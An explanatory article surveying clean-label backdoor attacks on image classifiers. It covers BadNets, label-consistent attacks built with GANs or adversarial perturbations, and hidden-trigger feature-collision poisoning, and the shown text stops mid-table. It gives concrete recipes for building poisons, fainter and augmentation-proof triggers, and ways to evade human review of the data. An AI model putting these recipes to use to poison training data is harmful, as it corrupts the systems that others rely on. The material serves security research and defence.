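# Label-consistent and hidden-trigger backdoor attacks on image classifiers

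## What is a backdoor attack, and why does it matter whether the poisoned images are correctly labelled?

In a backdoor attack on an image classifier, an attacker tampers with the training data so that a secret pattern, called the trigger, later controls the classifier's output. The trigger can be a small square in a corner, a sticker on a road sign or a faint texture over the whole picture. The classifier works about as well as an untampered one on ordinary images, so its owner has little reason to suspect it. When an image contains the trigger, the classifier outputs a target class that the attacker chose in advance. The training images that the attacker altered or inserted are called poisons.

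The first backdoor attacks, now called dirty-label attacks, used poisoned images with wrong labels, such as a picture of a dog with the trigger added and labelled "bird". In a clean-label attack, every poisoned image looks correctly labelled to a human. Two clean-label methods from 2019 influenced later work: the label-consistent attack, which makes the content of the poisoned images hard to learn, and the hidden-trigger attack, which keeps the trigger out of the training images.

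### How a classifier learns from labelled images

A neural network passes an image through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a set of weights, adds constants and applies a simple non-linear function. The resulting numbers are called activations, and the vector of activations at an inner layer, usually the last one before the output, is the image's representation. The space of all such vectors is the feature space. The final layer is linear. It computes one score per class as a weighted sum of the entries in the representation, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The network predicts the class with the highest probability. Because the scores depend only on the representation, two images with nearly the same representation will almost always receive the same class, however different they look to a person.

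Training searches for the weights θ that minimise the average loss over n labelled images:

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(x_i, y_i, \theta)$$

Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ is its label, and the loss L is large when the network gives that label a low probability, whether or not the label is correct. Training adjusts the weights slightly after each small random batch of images. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry, 2019) notes that the images the network gets wrong change the weights most.

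A developer can train a classifier from scratch, starting with random weights and adjusting every layer, or use transfer learning, which starts from a network that someone else has trained on other data. The developer can then use linear probing, which freezes the feature extractor (the part of the network that turns an image into its representation) and trains only a new last layer, or full fine-tuning, which updates all the layers.

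How the victim trains the classifier matters to an attacker who prepares poisons in advance. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020) point out in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* that many developers start from the same few public networks. The attacker can therefore often download the feature extractor that the victim will freeze, or one much like it. If the victim instead trains from scratch or fine-tunes the whole network, the attacker can only estimate the resulting representations.

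### The standard attack: BadNets

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described the standard dirty-label attack. The attacker picks a trigger and a target class, draws a random sample of training images from other classes and pastes the trigger onto copies of them. The attacker then labels every copy as the target class and adds it to the training set. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) represents the pasting with a mask m, which marks the pixels to overwrite. The poisoned image shows the trigger where m is 1 and the original image everywhere else.

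The wrong label is a large part of why the network learns the trigger. If a picture of a dog with a white square in the corner has the label "bird", the dog's features lead the network to answer "dog", which training counts as an error. The square appears in every poisoned image, always with the label "bird", so relying on it is the easiest way to lower the loss. The clean-label attack paper *Checkerboard* (2026) describes the trigger in such data as a strong shortcut.

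Gu and colleagues first tried this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a single bright pixel or a small pattern of pixels in the bottom right corner. For the single pixel, they tested all 90 pairs of a true digit and a false one. The error rate on clean digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, and at least 99.91% of triggered digits received the false label. They then attacked a detector of American traffic signs, using a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower as triggers, each about the size of a Post-it note. Depending on the trigger, the detector classified 90.3% to 94.2% of triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Average accuracy on clean signs was between 87.1% and 90.2%, against 90.0% for the untampered detector, but with the bomb as trigger, accuracy on speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. When they stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop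 sign near their office and photographed it, the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

### What the attacker controls

In *BadNets*, the attacker is a contractor whom a customer hires to train a network, and who returns it with a backdoor. The contractor can change anything about the training, and in some of the digit experiments Gu and colleagues adjusted the training settings so that training on the poisoned data would converge.

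*Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) describes a weaker attacker, who can add images to the training set of a face recognition system but doesn't know the network or the rest of the data and has no control over the training. About 50 poisoned images among roughly 600,000 were enough for the trigger to work more than 90% of the time.

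Clean-label research generally adopts this data-only threat model, in which the attacker alters or supplies a small part of the training data and somebody else trains the network in the ordinary way. In their main experiments, Turner and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the victim's architecture and training procedure and has access to similar data. They argue that most developers use standard architectures and that public datasets exist for most kinds of image. The attacker does not have the victim's network itself, so they must make the poisons with a surrogate model, a network that they train or download in its place.

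A dirty-label attacker needs a way to get false labels into the dataset, whereas a clean-label attacker can leave images on the internet for the victim to collect and label, as Guo and colleagues describe. An attacker can realistically get images into a dataset collected this way. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite a demonstration by Carlini and colleagues that someone could have taken control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, a dataset of web images, by buying expired domains that the dataset still pointed to.

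A backdoor attack also differs from targeted poisoning, though the two share some techniques. Targeted poisoning aims to change the prediction on one test image that the attacker picks beforehand and leaves unmodified, so it needs no trigger. A backdoor attack requires some access to the images the classifier sees in use, in order to add the trigger, but it works on any image the attacker can mark, including images that did not exist at training time. Many targeted attacks also use correctly labelled poisons, so the term "clean-label" can refer to either kind of attack.

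### Measuring an attack

Two numbers describe the result. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that the network f classifies correctly. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images from other classes that the network assigns to the target class. If T(x) is the image x with the trigger added, and y its true class, then

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \Pr[f(x) = y]$$

$$\text{ASR} = \Pr[f(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}} \mid y \neq y_{\text{target}}]$$

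An attacker wants a high ASR and an unchanged clean accuracy. The condition after the bar excludes images that already belong to the target class. Some papers omit it, including the survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). Without the condition, a flawless classifier with no backdoor would have an ASR of 10% on ten classes of equal size.

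Even with the condition in place, the floor on the success rate is not always zero. Some attacks target images from a single source class, and if that class resembles the target class, ordinary mistakes count as successes. Dey and Islam (2026) measured this in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* by training a network on clean labels and testing it with triggered images. The network classified 6.1% of triggered dog images as cats, but only 0.1% of triggered truck images as deer.

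Poison rates need similar care. The overall poison rate gives the poisons as a share of the whole training set, and the in-class poison rate gives them as a share of the target class. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training images in ten classes of 5,000 each, where the two rates differ by a factor of ten. These are the amounts that Turner and colleagues tested:

| Poisons | In-class poison rate | Overall poison rate |
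|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| 75 | 1.5% | 0.15% |
| 300 | 6% | 0.6% |
| 1,250 | 25% | 2.5% |
| 5,000 | 100% | 10% |

On CIFAR-10, 300 poisoned images make up 6% of the target class but 0.6% of the whole training set, so different papers can report the same attack at either rate. On a dataset with 1,000 equal classes, the two rates would differ by a factor of 1,000. Unlike a dirty-label attacker, a clean-label attacker who alters existing images can use only those in the target class, so the overall poisoning rate on CIFAR-10 cannot exceed 10%.

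### Why wrong labels give an attack away

Dirty-label attacks need few poisoned images. When Turner and colleagues reproduced the *BadNets* attack on CIFAR-10, about 75 were enough to produce a very successful backdoor. The weakness is that anyone who looks at one of these images can see that its label is wrong, though they would need a reason to look at it among 50,000 others.

Turner and colleagues tested how hard it would be to find mislabelled poisons in a training set of 50,000 images, 100 of which were poisoned. They trained a classifier on 1,024 images known to be clean and used it to compute the loss of every image in the training set. A mislabelled image should have a high loss, because a classifier trained on clean images gives the false label a low probability. They then inspected the images by hand, starting with the highest loss. The first 300 or so contained about 20 poisons,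 whereas 300 images drawn at random would contain fewer than one on average.

The method can reveal an attack, but it does poorly at removing the poisons. Most of the high-loss images were natural ones, and about 80 poisons were further down the list, roughly as many as a backdoor needs. But a reviewer who finds 20 pictures of other things labelled "airplane", all with the same pattern in the corner, knows that somebody has tampered with the data and what the trigger looks like. Turner and colleagues repeated the inspection with 300 of their own clean-label poisons and found that none of the 20 poisons with the highest loss was clearly mislabelled.

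Recent work supports checking labels with a model that has never seen them. Dey and Islam studied FLIP, an attack that changes only labels and leaves every image untouched, the reverse of a clean-label attack. Changing 3% of the labels in CIFAR-10 made a network classify 99.7% of triggered images from the source class as the target class. To find the false labels, Dey and Islam counted how many of each image's nearest neighbours in feature space had a different label. They scored this check by the probability that a false label looks more suspicious than a true one, so 0.5 is chance. For an attack that made a network classify dogs as cats, the check scored 0.546 with features from the poisoned network, which had learned from the false labels, and 0.967 with features from a public network that had never seen any of the labels. Finding most of the false labels did not always end the attack.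 After the best audit with the public network's features, followed by retraining, the backdoor was gone for one pair of classes, but about a quarter of it survived for three others.

People are much worse at spotting poisoned images when the labels are correct. Han and colleagues cite a study by Zeng and colleagues in which 48 professional annotators inspected poisons from 16 attacks. The annotators missed over 86% of the poisons that altered the image but not the label, a result close to chance. However, Goldblum and colleagues complained in their survey that many supposedly clean-label poisoning methods allowed such large changes that the images were visibly corrupted.

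### How much an image may change

Clean-label attackers therefore work under a limit on how far a poison may depart from the original image, usually stated as a norm, a measure of the size of the change. The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, an l-infinity limit of 8 would allow one trigger that Dey and Islam used, a faint wave that alters 951 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image by at most 6 levels. It would rule out another of their triggers, a patch that alters only nine pixels but by as much as 199 levels.

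The l2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so a limit on it restricts the overall change but lets the attacker decide how to distribute it. Turner and colleagues allowed an l2 change of up to 300. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, three for each pixel, so the attacker could shift every value by about 5 levels or shift just 36 values by 50 levels each.

Within such a limit the attacker looks for the most useful change, generally by projected gradient descent (PGD). *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) credits the method to Madry and colleagues and calls it arguably the most widely used attack of its type. Training holds the images fixed and adjusts the weights. PGD holds the weights of the surrogate model fixed and adjusts the pixels. It usually starts from a random point within the limit, computes how the loss would respond to a small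 change in each pixel value, and moves every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss. If the result lies outside the limit, PGD replaces it with the nearest image inside, which is the projection, and then it repeats the whole cycle. For an l-infinity limit of ε and a step size of α, one cycle is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(x^{t}, y, \theta)\right)\right)$$

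where $\Pi_\varepsilon$ is the projection. For an l2 limit, as *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) sets out, the step and the projection take a different form: the step follows the gradient itself, scaled to a fixed length, and the projection shrinks the total change until it fits. Turner and colleagues ran 100 steps, each 1.5% of the limit in size.

The procedure works for any quantity that has a gradient. An attacker can raise the loss for the true class, so that the surrogate model no longer recognises the image, or lower the loss for some other class. Feature collision, a technique that began in targeted poisoning, instead reduces the distance between the representations of two images.

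## How can a model learn a trigger from images that are already correctly labelled?

The simplest way to turn *BadNets* into a clean-label attack is to paste the trigger only onto images that already belong to the target class. An attacker who wants a network to output "bird" adds the pattern to some pictures of birds and leaves their labels unchanged. Turner and colleagues tried this on each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, using a 3-by-3-pixel black-and-white pattern in the bottom right corner, and the attack mostly failed. Even when they poisoned 25% of the target class, or 1,250 images, the attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one class. With fewer than 300 poisoned images, the attack had practically no effect.

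The attack fails because the content of the poisoned images is already enough to predict their labels. A network can learn to recognize a bird by its beak and feathers from thousands of clean pictures. The trigger would also work as a cue, but the network makes few mistakes on these images without it. *Checkerboard* describes this as a competition between the trigger and the ordinary content of the target class.

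A simplified calculation shows how one-sided the competition is. Suppose that one entry of the representation, r, responds only to the trigger, and that w is the weight connecting this entry to the score of the target class. The usual loss is the negative logarithm of p, the probability that the network gives to the image's label. One training step on a poison then changes the weight by

$$\Delta w = \eta\,(1 - p)\,r$$

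where η is the learning rate, a constant that sets the size of the steps. If the content of the image has already raised p to 0.99, the step is only 1% of its maximum size. A picture of a dog labelled "bird", to which the network gives a p of 0.01, produces a step 99 times as large. In a real network the earlier layers change too, but the size of the error also governs how much they change.

A clean-label attacker therefore needs images that still look like birds to a person but get a low bird probability from the network. Learning the trigger is then the easiest way to lower the loss. The label-consistent attack produces such images by slightly altering pictures from the target class so that their content is harder to classify. It then adds the trigger and leaves the labels unchanged.

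### How general the failure is

Other triggers designed for dirty-label attacks do even worse when the labels are correct. *Towards Sample-specific Backdoor Attack with Clean Labels via Attribute Trigger* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2023) tested two of them on 100 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. One trigger, WaNet, warps the image slightly, and the other, ISSBA, gives every image its own faint pattern. With 80% of the target class poisoned, the ASR was between 0.9% and 2.2%, about the same as random guessing among 100 classes. Competition from the content is part of the reason, but Zhu and colleagues also found that a pattern that varies from image to image is harder to learn than a fixed one.

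With a fixed patch, the result depends heavily on the dataset. In *Wicked Oddities*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) added the *BadNets* trigger to randomly chosen images from one class of CIFAR-10. On ResNet-18, a common image classifier, the ASR was 31% with 5% of the class poisoned, 45% with 10% and 78% with 20%. Turner and colleagues mostly obtained much lower ASRs, even with 25% of a class poisoned. The cause of the gap is unclear because the two groups used different networks and Nguyen and colleagues attacked only one class. On GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs, the ASR of the same attack stayed near 6% at all three poisoning rates. The plain trigger can therefore work, but an attacker who cannot see the victim's training would have trouble predicting whether it will.

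### First method: mixing in another class with a GAN

Turner and colleagues developed two ways of making images harder to classify. The first uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator network learns to turn vectors of numbers into realistic images while a second network learns to tell those images from real ones. The generator's input vectors form its latent space. A small move in this space usually changes the image only a little, so moving gradually from the vector for a frog to the vector for a horse produces a series of images that slowly change from one animal into the other.

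The attacker starts with an image $x_1$ from the target class and an image $x_2$ from some other class. The generator G only works in one direction, from vectors to images, so the attacker has to search for the vector whose image comes closest to each original:

$$z_i = \arg\min_{z} \|x_i - G(z)\|_2$$

Turner and colleagues did this with 1,000 steps of gradient descent per image. The attacker then mixes the two vectors and generates an image from the result:

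$$x = G\left((1-\tau)\,z_1 + \tau\,z_2\right)$$

The constant τ sets the degree of interpolation. At τ = 0 the generator reproduces the target-class image, and at τ = 1 it reproduces the image from the other class. (The paper's formula swaps the two weights, but its pictures and results follow the convention used here.) Finally, the attacker adds the trigger to x and gives it the label of $x_1$.

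The reproductions are imperfect, so the image changes visibly even at τ = 0. To improve them, Turner and colleagues trained each GAN only on the two classes they were mixing, although a single GAN for all the classes gave similar results. An earlier version of the paper, *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks* (Turner, Tsipras and Mądry), reports how τ affected an attack on the deer class. Values below 0.2 did no better than the plain trigger, while 0.2 and 0.3 did substantially better when 6% of the class was poisoned. Images made with τ above 0.2 began to look less like their labels, and the later tests all use 0.2.

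### Second method: adversarial perturbations

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image that makes a network misclassify it. Attackers usually add one at test time, to fool a finished network. Turner and colleagues instead add it to training images, which the victim's network then struggles to classify while it is learning. Given a surrogate model with weights θ, the attacker looks for the image within a distance ε of the original x that has the highest loss for the true label y:

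$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{\|x'-x\|_p \le \varepsilon} L(x', y, \theta)$$

PGD finds an approximate solution. The attacker then adds the trigger and submits the image with its true label, which is also the target class. The method depends on transfer, which means that a perturbation that fools one network tends to fool others, even those with different architectures.

The surrogate in the main tests is an adversarially trained network, which has been trained on perturbed images so that it resists small perturbations. To raise such a network's loss, PGD tends to add features that people recognise as belonging to another class, at least when the limit is large. Turner and colleagues found that perturbations from an ordinary surrogate worked about as well at an l2 limit of 300. At a limit of 600, the choice of surrogate made a large difference, which they attribute to the recognisable features.

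The limit also determines whether the poisons still look correctly labelled. Turner and colleagues compared l2 limits of 300, 600 and 1,200 and l-infinity limits of 8, 16 and 32 on the airplane class. The largest l2 limit would allow every pixel value to change by about 22 levels. With only 75 poisons, the two larger limits of each kind gave an ASR above 70%, compared with near zero for the plain trigger. But the largest limits often made an image appear to change class, and the middle ones occasionally did. At the smallest limits, the images looked much like the originals, even side by side. Turner and colleagues therefore adopted an l2 limit of 300, which weakened the attack but kept the labels plausible.

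### Results on CIFAR-10

The victim in these experiments was a residual network trained from scratch for 100,000 steps. The published code, *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks code* (Turner, Tsipras and Madry, 2019), puts each poisoned image in place of its original, so the training set still contains 50,000 images. At test time the attacker only has to add the trigger, because the perturbation is needed only during training. The code also measures success a little differently from the paper's definition. It counts how many test images switch to the target class when the trigger is added, leaving out those the network already assigns to that class without it, so the network's ordinary mistakes don't count as successes.

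Turner and colleagues ran both attacks against every class, with between 20 and 5,000 poisons. The first tests used the fully visible trigger. With adversarial perturbations at the l2 limit of 300, 75 poisons gave an ASR above 50% for half of the classes. These perturbations improved little on the plain trigger with 20 poisons, but improved on it greatly for almost every class with 75 or more. The GAN method also usually beat the plain trigger, though by a smaller margin, and its advantage was clearest at 75 and 300 poisons.

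An attacker who keeps the labels correct needs more poisoned images. About 75 are enough for a dirty-label attack, but the label-consistent attack with 75 succeeded on only some classes. Turner and colleagues describe their final version, which uses a faint trigger, as successful with 300 or more poisoned images, about four times as many as the dirty-label attack needs.

Clean accuracy was 87%, the same as without an attack, at every poisoning rate except the highest. When all 5,000 images of the target class were poisoned, accuracy dropped by up to 10 percentage points, because the network misclassified practically every clean test image from that class, one of ten in the dataset. Every training image of the class had contained the trigger, so the network had learned to require it. Guo and colleagues describe the same side effect in a clean-label attack that Alberti and colleagues published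 in 2018, which set the blue value of one particular pixel to zero in every image of the target class. Poisoning a whole class is therefore a poor strategy, since the network's owner would notice the drop in accuracy in an ordinary test.

### A fainter trigger

A black-and-white square in the corner of every poisoned image would look odd to a reviewer even if the labels were right, so Turner and colleagues tested a fainter version. They adjusted the nine pixels rather than overwriting them, adding a fixed amount, the amplitude, where the original pattern is white and subtracting it where the pattern is black. They did this in all three colour channels and kept the results between 0 and 255. An amplitude of 255 gives the original trigger, while at 16 the pattern is hard to see.

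Tests on the dog class used amplitudes of 16, 32, 64 and 255. The fainter triggers did not work at all with 75 poisons, but they did with 300 or more. At 300 poisons, the ASR rose steadily as the amplitude increased from 16 to 64, but increasing it to 255 made little further difference. Turner and colleagues also tested an amplitude of 32 on all ten classes, and it succeeded on each with 300 or more poisons. In these tests, the attacker needed more poisons to hide the trigger from a reviewer.

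The trigger can be stronger at test time than in the training images, because a reviewer may look through the training set but often nobody looks at the images that a working classifier receives. Turner and colleagues, borrowing an idea from Chen and colleagues, trained networks on poisoned images whose trigger had an amplitude of 16, then tested them with the full-strength pattern. Whenever the faint trigger had an ASR above 20%, the full-strength trigger raised it to nearly 100%. The networks had evidently learned to respond to the pattern itself, and responded more strongly when it was stronger. A defender who tested such a network only with the faint trigger from the training data would seriously underestimate the backdoor.

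### Data augmentation

Most developers train on randomly altered copies of their images as well as the originals, a practice called data augmentation. Turner and colleagues used a standard CIFAR-10 procedure that mirrors images at random and shifts them by up to 2 pixels, cutting off whatever falls outside the frame. Mirroring moves a trigger from the bottom right corner to the bottom left, and shifting can cut off part of it. The attacker can't prevent this, because it happens after they have handed over the poisoned images.

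Augmentation made the trigger in one corner practically useless. Turner and colleagues fixed this by placing a copy in each of the four corners, mirrored so that the pattern stays the same when the image is flipped. At least one copy then stays in the image after any shift. The earlier version of the paper describes a test on the frog class in which the four-corner trigger had an ASR above 80% under augmentation with 300 or more poisoned images. Without augmentation, four corners worked no better than one, so the improvement did not come simply from covering more pixels.

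Augmentation also made the four-corner attack more successful. Turner and colleagues suggest that the altered copies make the images harder to classify and so push the network to rely on the trigger. They call this a conjecture and did not test it separately, though it fits the rest of their account. An attacker who expects augmentation can easily adapt to it, so it is not a reliable defence.

The final attack combined l2 perturbations of 300, a trigger in all four corners, a trigger amplitude of 16 during training, and data augmentation. Clean accuracy was 92%, which is normal for this network with augmentation. Turner and colleagues claimed only that the labels would look right to a person, not that outlier filters would miss the poisoned images.

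### An attacker who knows less

In the tests so far, the attacker knew the victim's architecture and had images from the same dataset. Turner and colleagues also tried the attack without either advantage. They trained the surrogate on 50,000 images from CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes and image size as CIFAR-10. They gave it a VGG-style architecture, an older design without the shortcut connections of a residual network, because perturbations transfer relatively poorly between VGG-style and residual networks. The attack was weaker than before but still did much better than the plain trigger.

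They tested an even simpler method for an attacker who has no generative model. It mixes the pixels of a target-class image x directly with those of a random image z from CINIC-10:

$$x' = (1-\tau)\,x + \tau\,z$$

This too beat the plain trigger, though it was generally weaker than mixing in a GAN's latent space. The two results suggest that the attack does not depend on precise knowledge of the victim, but they are a fairly mild test because CINIC-10 closely resembles CIFAR-10. An attacker working with a less familiar kind of image might not find such a good substitute.

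### Does the network really rely on the trigger?

If the attack succeeds because the poisoned images' content is too hard to classify and the network relies on the trigger instead, the network should classify these images correctly with the trigger and incorrectly without it. Turner and colleagues tested this by poisoning 300 images of the automobile class and measuring the loss on them throughout training, with and without the trigger.

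The loss on training images with the trigger was about as low as on clean images, and often much lower. When the trigger was removed from the same images, the loss stayed high until the end of training. The other nine classes showed the same pattern. Since the two measurements differ only in the trigger, this is fairly strong evidence that the network relied on it. A network can also memorise unusual training images one by one, but the high loss without the trigger shows that this one had not. If it had, removing a few pixels should have made little difference.

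Turner and colleagues compare the poisons' loss with the average training loss, but not with the loss on target-class images that have the trigger but no perturbation. If their explanation is right, the loss on those images should be low with or without the trigger. Confirming this would link the perturbation more directly to the model's reliance on the trigger.

Perturbing an image makes its content harder to learn but doesn't destroy it. Zhu and colleagues showed this by perturbing every image in their 100-class ImageNet training set, using an adversarially trained network, and then training new networks on the result. At the largest perturbation budget, 16/255, accuracy on clean images fell from 86.0% to 76.7% for a VGG-16 network and from 79.8% to 64.8% for a ResNet-18. Networks can therefore still learn a good deal from perturbed images when there is nothing easier to learn. Zhu and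 colleagues take this as evidence of how powerful ordinary content is. The result also helps explain why the label-consistent attack needs an easily learned trigger in addition to images whose content is hard to learn.

### Why blurry images work less well

Adversarial perturbations and the GAN both make images hard to classify, but the perturbations gave much better results, especially when the changes were large, so difficulty alone can't explain the difference. Turner and colleagues propose that it arises because, at test time, the trigger appears on a clear picture of something else and has to outweigh everything in that picture.

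The argument is easier to follow with a margin m, the score of the target class minus the highest score of any other class. In a simplified picture, the content of the image contributes c to the margin and the trigger contributes a:

$$m = c + a$$

The network outputs the target class when m is positive. Training on the poisons makes a only as large as needed to classify them correctly with some confidence, so the sign and size of c in the poisons determine how strong the trigger becomes.

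| Image with the trigger | Contribution of the content, c | What the trigger must contribute, a |
|---|---|---|
| Poison with unaltered content | Clearly positive | Almost nothing |
| Poison with blurred or very noisy content | Close to zero | A small amount |
| Poison with an adversarial perturbation | Negative, because it contains features of another class | Enough to outweigh those features |
| Test image from another class | Strongly negative | Enough to outweigh a clear picture |

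The GAN's images tend to be blurry and lack strong features of any class. A slight association between the trigger and the target class is enough to classify them correctly, but it is too weak to override a sharp photograph of a truck. An adversarial perturbation adds features of a wrong class, which people may or may not notice, and the network has to learn to output the target class despite them. This is close to what the attacker needs at test time, and to what happens in a dirty-label attack, where the whole content of the image belongs to a different class.

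To test this idea, Turner and colleagues replaced both methods with random Gaussian noise, which makes an image harder to classify without adding features of another class. They added noise with standard deviations from 1 to 256 to images of dogs before adding the trigger. A little noise made the attack somewhat more successful than the trigger alone, but more noise sharply reduced the ASR, even though the images were extremely hard to classify. The attack's success therefore depends on more than how hard the poisoned images are to classify.

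The result fits the proposed explanation well, but the test is indirect. It covers a single class, and heavy noise differs from GAN blur. Turner and colleagues present the account as one potential explanation. The results for different values of τ give the account a little more support, because the visibly imperfect images at τ = 0 worked no better than the plain trigger, and success improved only once the images contained enough of another class.

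### Hard images without any perturbation

If a network learns the trigger because the rest of the image is hard to learn from, an attacker should also benefit from choosing images that are already hard. Gao and colleagues tried this in 2023, according to *A Set of Generalized Components to Achieve Effective Poison-only Clean-label Backdoor Attacks* (2025). They picked images that had a high loss or a large gradient on a clean network, or that the network often misclassified during training after having classified them correctly. Adding triggers to these images strengthened clean-label attacks.

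Nguyen and colleagues left the content of the images alone and varied only which ones they poisoned, so their tests isolate the effect of selection. In one experiment, they ranked the images of the target class by difficulty and poisoned 10% of the class each time, drawing from increasingly hard parts of the ranking. The trigger was a faint wave across the whole image. The ASR rose as the images became harder, as the explanation predicts.

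In the main attack, the attacker has images from the target class only and cannot train a classifier to measure how difficult each image is. The attacker therefore uses a public network pre-trained on ImageNet to compute a representation of each image, then chooses the images furthest from their 50 nearest neighbours in the class. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on ResNet-18 with the *BadNets* trigger.

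| Dataset | In-class poison rate | Random images | Hard images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 30.8% | 90.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 45.0% | 92.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20% | 78.3% | 99.3% |
| GTSRB | 5% | 5.7% | 6.8% |
| GTSRB | 10% | 5.8% | 8.5% |
| GTSRB | 20% | 6.1% | 21.3% |

On CIFAR-10, the choice of images mattered more than their number. A well-chosen 5% of the class worked better than 20% chosen at random. This is good independent evidence for the idea behind the label-consistent attack, because the images had not been perturbed.

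The traffic signs are the exception, because choosing hard images barely helped there until 20% of the class was poisoned, and even then about four out of five attacks failed. This is possibly because the dataset contains few hard images. The networks classified about 99% of clean signs correctly, against 95% of clean CIFAR-10 images, so the image content is enough to predict nearly every label. The pre-trained network had also been trained on very different photographs, so it may have been bad at identifying hard signs. The type of trigger mattered more on this dataset. With randomly chosen signs, the faint wave across the whole image had an ASR of about 48% at all three poison rates, compared with 6% for the small patch.

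## How can a trigger be planted when no training image contains it?

Every poison in the label-consistent attack contains the trigger, so a reviewer who finds a few poisons can see what the trigger looks like. The hidden-trigger attack keeps the trigger out of the training data. The attacker slightly alters images from the target class until a pre-trained network gives them nearly the same representations as triggered images from another class. A classifier trained on these poisons learns to associate those representations with the target class, so it assigns images with the trigger to that class at test time.

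The attack works best against linear probing, because a last layer trained on fixed representations gives the same output for a triggered image and an altered image with the same representation.

### Feature collision

The underlying technique, feature collision, comes from targeted poisoning. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, start with the test image that the attacker wants misclassified, such as a photograph of a fish, and a base image from the class that the attacker wants the network to output, such as a dog. The attacker then looks for a poison p that looks like the base image but has nearly the same representation as the test image:

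$$p = \arg\min_{x} \|f(x) - f(x_{\text{test}})\|_2^2 + \beta\,\|x - x_{\text{base}}\|_2^2$$

Here f(x) is the representation of x. The first term is the distance to the fish in feature space, the second is the distance to the dog in pixels, and the constant β sets the balance between them. The search starts at the base image and repeats two steps. The first moves the pixels slightly in the direction that reduces the distance in feature space. The second pulls the result, $\hat{x}$, part of the way back towards the base image:

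$$x \leftarrow \frac{\hat{x} + \lambda\beta\, x_{\text{base}}}{1 + \lambda\beta}$$

where λ is the step size. Such poisons exist for the same reason that adversarial perturbations do, which is that a small change to the pixels can move the representation a long way.

An untampered classifier would classify the poison as a fish, but a person would label it a dog. Training corrects this error by moving the decision boundary, the surface on which the two classes have equal scores, until the poison is on the dog side. The fish photograph is so close to the poison in feature space that it usually ends up on the dog side too, even though it was never in the training set.

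Shafahi and colleagues tested this on InceptionV3, a network pre-trained on ImageNet. They froze everything except the last layer and trained that layer to separate dogs from fish, using 900 images of each. They attacked 1,099 test images one at a time, each time adding one poison image to the training set and retraining the layer. All 1,099 attacks succeeded, and the median confidence in the wrong class was 99.6%. Accuracy on clean images fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points, from 99.5%. An earlier method by Koh and Liang had succeeded 57% of the time on the same task.

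The decision boundary rotated by 23 degrees on average, which supports the explanation that the poison works by moving it. But the perfect success rate depended partly on the small dataset. The representation had 2,048 entries, so the last layer had more weights than there were training images (1,801) and could fit every label, including the poison's. Shafahi and colleagues point out that an attacker can't generally expect 100% success.

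Later targeted attacks use several poisons instead of trying to match the test image with one. Goldblum and colleagues describe two that try to place the test image inside a shape whose corners are the poisons. This suits a linear last layer because its boundary between two classes is flat, so if all the corners are on one side, everything between them is too. The original version is still used to test defences. Han and colleagues included it in their 2026 experiments and assumed that the attacker knew the victim's feature extractor.

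### From one image to a backdoor

Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, turned feature collision into a backdoor attack by choosing a different representation for the poison to match. They take an image from the source class, the class whose images the attacker wants misclassified, and paste the trigger onto it to get a triggered image $\tilde{s}$. They then start with an image t from the target class and look for a poison z:

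$$\arg\min_{z} \|f(z) - f(\tilde{s})\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|z - t\|_\infty < \varepsilon$$

The limit ε on the change to any pixel value is usually 16 on the scale from 0 to 255, or about 6% of the full range. The poisoned image still looks like a picture from the target class, and its label is correct. The attacker never releases the triggered image, so even a reviewer who identified a poisoned image would not learn what the trigger looks like.

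A single poison of this kind might work only for that particular source image, with the trigger in that particular position. Saha and colleagues therefore make many poisons together and keep changing the triggered images that the poisons have to match. For K poisons, the procedure is:

1. Choose K random images from the target class as the starting versions of the poisons.
2. Choose K random images from the source class and paste the trigger onto each at a random position.
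3. Go through the poisons in order and pair each with the closest triggered image, in feature space, that doesn't yet have a partner.
4. Adjust every poison by one step of PGD, within the limit ε, to bring its representation closer to its partner's.
5. Return to step 2 with new source images and positions, and stop when the total distance between partners is small.

The one-to-one pairing prevents all the poisons from gathering around a few triggered images. Pairing them in order is greedy and may not find the best overall arrangement. The Hungarian algorithm would find it, but more slowly. The repeated sampling in step 2 keeps a poison from matching the details of one photograph, because its partner changes every time. The successive partners share the source class and the trigger, so the poison moves towards the region where such images lie.

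Making 100 poisons took 5,000 rounds, or about five minutes on one graphics card. *DRL-CLBA* (2026) applies the same principle to speech classifiers, altering recordings from the target class so that their representations approach those of triggered recordings from the source class.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a representation has only two entries. The first separates the source class from the target class, and the second responds to the trigger. The last layer multiplies each entry by its own weight and adds the results. A positive sum classifies the image as the target class, and a negative sum as the source class.

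| Image | Representation | Score with weights (1, 0) | Score with weights (1, 1.5) |
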